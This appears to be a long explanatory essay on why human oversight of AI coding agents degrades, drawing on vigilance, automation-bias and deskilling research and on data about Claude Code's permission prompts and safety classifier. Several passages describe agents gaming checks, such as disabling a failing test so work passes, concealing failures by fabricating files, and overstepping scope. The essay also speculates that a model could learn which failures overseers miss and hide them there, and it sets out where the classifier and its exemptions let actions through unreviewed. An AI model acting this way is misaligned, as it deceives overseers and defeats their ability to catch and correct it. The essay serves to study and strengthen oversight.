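Both groups detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand. Once the automation took over the gauges, participants whose automation alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose automation had constant reliability. The gap was statistically clear from the second block onwards, and the 1993 paper also reports a substantial gap after about 20 minutes.

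For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. Participants who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a fixed view of a device when first using it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. If automation behaves the same way every time, the person has no reason to revise that view.

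Another condition in the 1993 paper distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The misses appeared when other work competed for their attention. If boredom had caused the misses, people with nothing else to do should have performed worst.

This matches the developer's situation, since she has her own code to write while the agent works. An agent that has behaved the same way for weeks also resembles the automation whose reliability stayed constant. The experiment's numbers apply less well, because even its more reliable automation missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test such systems.

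### Automation bias

Complacency is about how much an operator checks, while automation bias is about what she decides. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which she follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simulated mission with or without an automated aid. The gauges were accurate, but the aid sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students with the aid missed more of the unannounced events than students who had only the gauges. Many also followed the wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

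The developer would make an omission error by overlooking the disabled test because the monitor raised no alert. They would make a commission error by releasing the change because the agent recommended it, even though the log entry about the test was open beside the recommendation.

In their 2010 review of both lines of research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Both can contribute to an omission error. The developer who overlooks the disabled test may have stopped reading the log, which is complacency, and may also have taken the lack of an alert as proof that nothing was wrong, which is bias.

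In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, though training may still reduce it. Emailing developers to be careful after a missed failure is therefore a weak remedy. The participants in the 1992 experiment had received the same kind of warning before they began.

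The order in which an operator receives information can make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. A developer who reads "all changes are safe" at the top of a summary starts from that conclusion, but if she reads the changes first, she can compare the summary with her own judgement.

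### The low-prevalence effect

Rarity alone can make people miss things, even without automation. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping photographs. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's (2007) summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

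People who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets typically lead to fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. A reviewer who almost never raises a false alarm may therefore look careful while missing many targets.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many searchers see the rare target but have already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools in 1,400 pictures and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer.

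| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed without the correction key | Missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When searchers had a key for correcting their responses, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. They used the key almost exclusively to correct misses, so they had often realised their mistake a moment too late. This supports giving operators an easy way to withdraw a hasty approval.

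However, letting searchers correct their answers doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, searchers who could make corrections still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. The option to correct an answer helps someone who saw the target and answered too fast, but not someone who stopped looking before reaching it.

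Training does not fully prevent people from missing rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners still missed them (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of breast cancers in clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common, as HealthManagement reports in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in their own experiment spent less than three seconds on each picture.

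The rarity of each kind of failure also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of this gap may be due to a lack of practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items.

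An AI agent could create the same situation. One in 100 of its changes might be faulty, and most of those faults might be formatting errors that the developer sees every day. An edit that sends customer data to an outside server might occur only once in 100,000 changes. Her good record on formatting errors would be weak evidence that she would catch the data leak.

Telling people to slow down may not be enough. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and that it also increased false alarms.

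### When checking less is rational

An operator who pays little attention to a reliable system may be making a sensible choice. If failures are rare and easy to fix, the time it takes to check for them is better used elsewhere. Economists call it rational inattention when people ignore information that would take more effort to process than it is worth. If operators are doing this, some of what researchers call complacency is good judgement.

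A check is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < failure rate × harm per failure × share of failures that the check catches

Suppose each check takes the developer two minutes and her time costs the company $60 an hour, so a check costs $2. The figures below are invented, though the 70% catch rate in most rows matches the searchers' result in the 2005 experiment when targets were rare.

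| Change by the agent | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Catch rate | Expected harm prevented | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | 1 in 100 | $50 | 70% | $0.35 | No |
| Layout of an invoice | 1 in 100 | $500 | 70% | $3.50 | Yes |
| Layout of an invoice, after the agent improves | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 70% | $0.35 | No |
| Discount rule for all customers | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | 70% | $140 | Yes |
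| Discount rule, checked by someone who barely understands it | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | 1% | $2 | Break-even |

The objection holds for the help page, and for the invoice layout once the agent has improved. A developer who stops checking those changes will eventually miss a failure, but that alone would not prove she had checked too little. The same level of reliability does not justify skipping the check for the discount rule, because a failure there costs 400 times as much as a bad invoice layout. The last row shows that a reviewer who catches almost nothing costs as much as she saves, even where the harm is severe, so a company should care about the quality of its checks as well as their number.

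The calculation also requires a failure rate that the developer rarely knows. For the discount rule, checking stops being worthwhile only when the agent fails less than once in 70,000 changes. To be 95% confident of such a low rate from experience, she would need a record of about 210,000 changes without a failure. A few hundred good changes feel like strong evidence but are far too few. The record must also include failures that nobody noticed, which she can find only by checking.

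Each check takes the developer two minutes, while the company and its customers bear most of the cost of a wrong discount. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for her even when it leaves everyone else worse off.

The experiments give further reason to doubt that people reduce their checking in proportion to the risk. In the 1992 experiment, automation with constant reliability needed much closer watching when it missed seven faults per block than when it missed two. Yet detection did not differ significantly between the two subgroups, though they were too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants with constant reliability also missed more faults than those with alternating reliability, without steering or managing fuel measurably better, and this does not look like an efficient trade.

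People respond to incentives to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. But when reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling developers that a data leak matters more than a formatting error may therefore help, but how often they encounter each will probably still affect what they notice.

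### From gauges to text logs

Compared with the laboratory tasks, an agent's log makes failures easier to miss in some ways and harder in others. A double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, and a fault in the flight simulation lasted ten seconds, but a line in a log stays there for the developer to read later. A brief lapse of attention should therefore do less harm, provided that the agent's action can wait or the developer can reverse it.

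Other differences make the developer's task harder. Participants in the experiments knew exactly what they were looking for, but she may not know in advance what a failure will look like in a log. She may also have to connect a deleted line in one file with a changed setting in another, which is harder if she no longer understands that part of the code. The experiments mostly measured whether people perceived a signal, so their detection rates don't account for failures that people miss because they don't understand what they see.

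Failures in an agent's log may also be much rarer than the signals in the experiments. Three well-known curves of the vigilance decrement come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a developer who reads one action a minute would see a harmful one about once every four working weeks. The laboratory results on rarity suggest that she would do worse than the searchers who missed 30% of targets, but we can't predict from them how much worse.

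Network security is a closer comparison to AI monitoring than radar is. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who investigate long lists of mostly false alerts, which is tedious and demands sustained attention. Researchers have observed the vigilance decrement in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control. This makes it more likely that the decrement also affects people who review AI alerts. The analogy is weaker for a developer who reads an agent's full log, because she has to follow an argument as it develops as well as tell one alert from the next.

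Automation bias may carry over most strongly, because an agent's log contains explanations as well as facts. Unlike a faulty gauge, an agent can fluently explain why its mistake was the right choice. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

The same paper describes shortcuts that experienced developers took when supervising coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, so they can be rational for minor changes. But they fail with the disabled test, because the plan may never have mentioned it and the code passes only because the agent switched off the test that would have failed.

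## How operators lose their understanding of the system and the skill to judge it

An operator can stay alert, read every line on her screen and still not know what the system is doing or why. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, this may have happened because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the pilots gave the autopilot a clear instruction but misunderstood how it would carry it out.

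People who hand a task to automation become worse at detecting its failures, working out what state the system is in, and taking over by hand. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The term refers to what people know and can do rather than their formal role, so a developer who has to approve every release may still be out of the loop.

Suppose an operator comes back from lunch to find that an AI agent has spent 40 minutes on a billing bug and the invoice totals no longer add up. She doesn't know which of the agent's three attempted fixes is still in the code, or why it gave up on the first. She could probably find out in an hour of reading. If she has also stopped writing billing code herself, she may lose the skill to judge what she reads, which would take much longer to rebuild.

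### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation itself might cause operators to lose both their understanding of the system and the skill to judge it. The paper was about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong.

She argues that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets whatever is left, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

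Taking over requires skill that fades without use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. After years of watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner and struggle to tell whether the swings on his display come from the fault or from his own adjustments. He also takes over only when the process is already going wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

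Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The company could face the same problem. Its current reviewers learned the billing system by writing it, but a developer who joins next year may only ever review what the agent writes.

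An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in within seconds must act without that picture.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring can be an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't do so in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until operators can no longer control it. For example, an AI agent that keeps retrying a failing payment service without reporting the failures could hide an outage.

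Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argued for this rather than testing it in an experiment, and some of her premises are stronger than others. She cited studies of how experienced and inexperienced operators differ, but asserted without evidence that experienced operators become like inexperienced ones when they stop practising. She also claimed that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, which is more than the workplace evidence on vigilance supports. The monitoring task is impossible only where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer can check an invoice's total by adding it up, for example, even if they couldn't write the code that produced it.

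For coding agents, the premises about operators' knowledge of the system and their picture of its current state carry over best. Plant operators also lose fine timing, which has no obvious counterpart in reviewing code.

### Experiments in which the automation failed

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice, helped participants choose a route. They varied how much of the decision the system took over, and then the system failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

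Navigation was the participants' only task, so competing work can't explain this result. In the flight simulations that demonstrated automation complacency, by contrast, people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. Removing an operator's other tasks may therefore not solve the out-of-the-loop problem.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, including this one, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a system takes over later stages or does more within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and the results. A negative value for performance means people did worse with more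 automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped as long as it worked, but made things worse when it failed. All four results were statistically significant except the one for workload, which narrowly missed. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the correlation was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness.

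Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. These numbers therefore measure how consistently results moved in one direction, but not the size of the effect. An average of −0.34 could mean that people recovered slightly more slowly or failed badly.

The researchers found the sharpest trade-off where automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers suggested that people remember a situation better when they have to make the decision themselves, which is plausible.

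A coding agent is well past that boundary because it reads the code, diagnoses the bug, chooses a fix and makes the edit. A tool that located the bug and left the fix to the developer would stay on the safer side.

Not every experiment fits the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared levels of automation in a dynamic control task. In the meta-analysis, automation had practically no relation to recovery in that experiment (+0.03), and situation awareness improved with more automation (+0.60).

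Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can derive from simple tasks. Their objection has some force, because the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. A company that deploys agents can reasonably treat the direction of the trade-off as a warning, but it can't use the experiments to predict how much worse its developers will perform when an agent fails.

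### Skill loss and the colonoscopy study

People in most of these experiments had used the automation only briefly, so they had little time to lose existing skills. The best-known evidence on skill loss with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced a system for marking suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies.

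From late 2021, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers mainly measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can develop into cancer).

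The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if nothing else had changed, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It was also very uneven. The rates below after the introduction of AI for centres 2 and 4 follow from the study's published counts.

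| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | 12 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | 8 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | 4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | 1 |

The centres with the highest rates had the largest declines, perhaps because their doctors had more skill to lose. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could also arise because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI.

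Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on AI days as well. The rate on those days was 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. But the later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which Budzyń and colleagues would have expected to raise the rate.

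Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument. Doctors who handled nearly twice as many examinations may have hurried. She also notes that the study doesn't make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

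Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. The detection rate doesn't distinguish a doctor who has picked up a lazy way of looking, and might correct it in a week, from one who can no longer recognise a flat growth and would need retraining.

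Later work has not settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial using a quality measure from Norway's national registry, states that evidence is still scarce on whether the technology improves or deskills doctors.

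A developer who delegates whole tasks to an AI agent gets less practice than the Polish doctors, who still performed every examination themselves, with or without the AI's marks. Her skills could therefore fade faster, but colonoscopy studies can't show whether they do.

### What developers do when they supervise coding agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did most of their oversight before and after a task and rarely watched an agent run. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did tended to skim.

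The researchers think task size explains this. The developers had divided their work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so checking the output seemed enough. Some reviewed it thoroughly, and one read and approved every line. Others let the agent run without restrictions when they were building prototypes.

Many of them found reviewing hard because they had not written the code, which is an everyday form of the out-of-the-loop problem. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time working out how the code set it. Every correction made reviewing harder, because an agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, and the developer then had to review everything again.

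The developers coped by taking shortcuts. The most consequential was treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. Some spent time agreeing on a plan with the agent, then judged the work by the quality of the plan. One said he didn't care what the agent did in between. But developers can't learn from a plan about a step the agent didn't include in it, as with the disabled test.

Experienced developers don't all trust plans, and the interviews themselves contain reasons for distrust. One developer found that an agent would make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. Another noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents were doing things he hadn't asked for. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers kept the plan visible throughout the work because they did not expect agents to stick to it. One used a tool that repeated the goal at the end of every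 prompt.

Developers also trusted agents more where they knew less. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but by his own account he was not qualified to judge Go code. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

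Dhanorkar and her colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair for small tasks. But the study relied on developers' own accounts of their work and didn't measure how many failures they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 mostly delegated small tasks. The study is good evidence that developers take these shortcuts, but it doesn't show how common or harmful the shortcuts are when an agent works alone for hours.

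### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these ideas and go further, claiming that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An operator who delegates work practises less, thinks less critically about the task and loses track of what the agent is doing. She then approves more of its actions without proper scrutiny.

They also describe a potential feedback loop. AI developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how often users disapprove of their actions. If operators approve carelessly and developers count each approval as a success, training can favour outputs that get approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make careful judgement even harder.

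A company that watches only the approval rate could mistake operators' fatigue for an improvement in the agent. Suppose the billing agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and operators reject only faulty ones. Attentive operators reject 35, so the approval rate is 96.5%. Tired operators reject 10, so the rate rises to 99%, even though the agent has not improved and the number of faulty changes that go live has risen from 15 to 40.

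Some steps in the argument have much better support than others.

| Step | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People who watch instead of doing the work understand the system less well | Laboratory experiments with mixed results, and developers' own accounts | Supported, but the size of the effect with agents is unknown |
| Regular use of AI weakens unaided skill | The before-and-after study of colonoscopy | Possible, not established |
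| Operators who understand less approve more bad actions | Research on automation bias, and developers' accounts of shortcuts | Plausible, but the interviews did not measure it |
| Careless approvals enter training as signs of success | Training on human ratings is common | Conjecture for approvals that operators give at work |
| Training on them makes agents' output easier to approve without thought | Users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily | Conjecture for agents |
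| Such output weakens operators' judgement further | People mistake a fluent style for accuracy | Conjecture as a lasting effect |

Some of the support is also less independent or less direct than it seems. Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which relies on those interviews for several of its points about coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But according to Zhou's description, that research recorded brain activity during the writing, and less effort during a task doesn't show that an ability has faded afterwards.

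The slogan also conflates supervising work with no longer doing it, but a company can have its operators supervise and still do some of the work themselves. Skill weakens, if at all, because operators stop doing the work. A senior engineer who reviews her colleagues' code and still writes her own may become a better reviewer over the years. The evidence gives more reason to worry about operators who only supervise than about supervision itself.

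Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. Earlier research has found agents that concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could also predict what a particular operator never opens could hide its failures there. This remains conjecture, but it would work even against an operator whose attention had not declined.

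### Adaptation, better tools and more reliable agents

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and that current findings describe a passing phase. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also expect agents to change too quickly for people to catch up.

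The objection that people adapt is persuasive about working methods, but much less so about skills that nobody practises. Developers have learned to divide up tasks, agree on specifications and keep reminding agents of the goal. But they have also adapted by trusting the plan, which saves time because they check less. Learning to manage an agent also doesn't preserve the ability to write billing code.

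Others expect better explanations, activity logs and interfaces to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they object that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise the operator lacks.

Software can detect failures that have a clear definition. For example, it can report every disabled test, however attentive the developer is, but it can't determine whether a new discount rule is what the company intended. Onnasch and her colleagues found no evidence that clearer displays reduced the trade-off, but they had too few experiments to rule it out. Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that the division of decisions between person and machine also matters, and a better display of the agent's choices doesn't change that division.

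The last objection is that better-aligned systems, which more reliably do what people intend, will need less watching. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that a flexible system serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes, and that users' ratings don't reliably show whether anyone is overseeing it properly.

This objection is stronger than their reply suggests, because greater reliability can outweigh worse oversight. Suppose the agent's failure rate falls from 1 in 100 changes to 1 in 1,000, while the share of failures the developer catches falls from 70% to 10%. Over 100,000 changes, she would miss 90 failures instead of 300.

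That holds only if the remaining failures are no more harmful than the old ones. If the agent has stopped making formatting errors but still occasionally corrupts the customer database, 90 uncaught failures could do far more harm than the earlier 300. The company would also have to know that the failure rate had fallen, and it couldn't learn that from its developers' approvals, because the developers now miss nine failures in ten.

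## Approving each action, or watching and interrupting

An operator can approve each of an agent's actions (staying "in the loop") or watch the agent run and interrupt when necessary (staying "on the loop"). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case, because people have used it both ways and Anthropic has published data on each. At launch, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Since August 2026, the default for many users has been a third arrangement, in which an automated classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place.

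### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny when a system repeatedly asks them to approve actions. It appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of permission prompts users accept at 93% in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

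Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. They may well, but the percentages don't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, an attentive user who rejects only harmful commands will approve 99.9% of them. A plan also combines many decisions, so users who object to 3% of individual steps will reject about 39% of plans that contain 16 independent steps, even if they pay the same attention to both.

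Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A company may therefore mistake tired developers' repeated approvals for growing trust and widen an agent's permissions.

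Even an alert operator who reads each prompt carefully can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

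*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a field study, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' finished work. The agents submitted it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for a decision before they enter a project. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their average comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

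The data fit both habituation and justified trust. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

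### A dangerous command among routine ones

Approval rates can't show how many harmful actions people catch, because nobody knows how many harmful actions they saw. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

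The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands were stopped by only the testers or only the classifier, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
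| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were evidently harder for people too.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, and the vigilance decrement may have contributed. However, each tester encountered only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic didn't report in its post whether the command's position was random, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts. The later catch rate may be lower because the testers who got that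 far were the ones who clicked fastest.

Other features of the study probably made the testers look worse than developers at work would. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and approving a command that deletes everything is not unreasonable in a disposable environment. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline.

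The post also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands or how often the classifier blocked them. A tester who rejected every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of a separate result in the same post, about attacks through hidden instructions, and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the danger (Willison, 2026). It is reasonable to ask for independent confirmation of the tester study too.

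People had a much higher catch rate in an experiment from outside the company. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass for an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

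That is more than four times the testers' rate, although the excesses were less blatant than a dangerous command. Yan's participants saw few prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. The testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. Research on rare targets would predict this difference, because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The 13.6% therefore applies to one arrangement of prompts, and a company can't assume that its own reviewers will do as badly or any better.

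### What the classifier misses

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

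The classifier first runs a fast filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower step that re-examines what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its employees were using, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
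|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate from the tester study falls within that interval, so the two results are compatible, although they come from different versions and different kinds of command.

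A command that researchers insert into a session may be unrelated to the user's request, which makes it easier to recognise as unauthorised. The real cases are harder in this respect because the agent was trying to help. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

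But the 52 cases can't show whether a person would have done better. They come from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the same weakness, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to Yan's summary of the results, auto mode missed some actions that went too far.

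For the billing agent, the exemption for edits inside the project may matter more than any miss rate. When the agent switches off a failing test, it edits a project file, so the classifier never reviews the change. Manual approval would have given the developer a chance to object. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can inspect them later in the version history, but that protects the company only if someone inspects them before the release.

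### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

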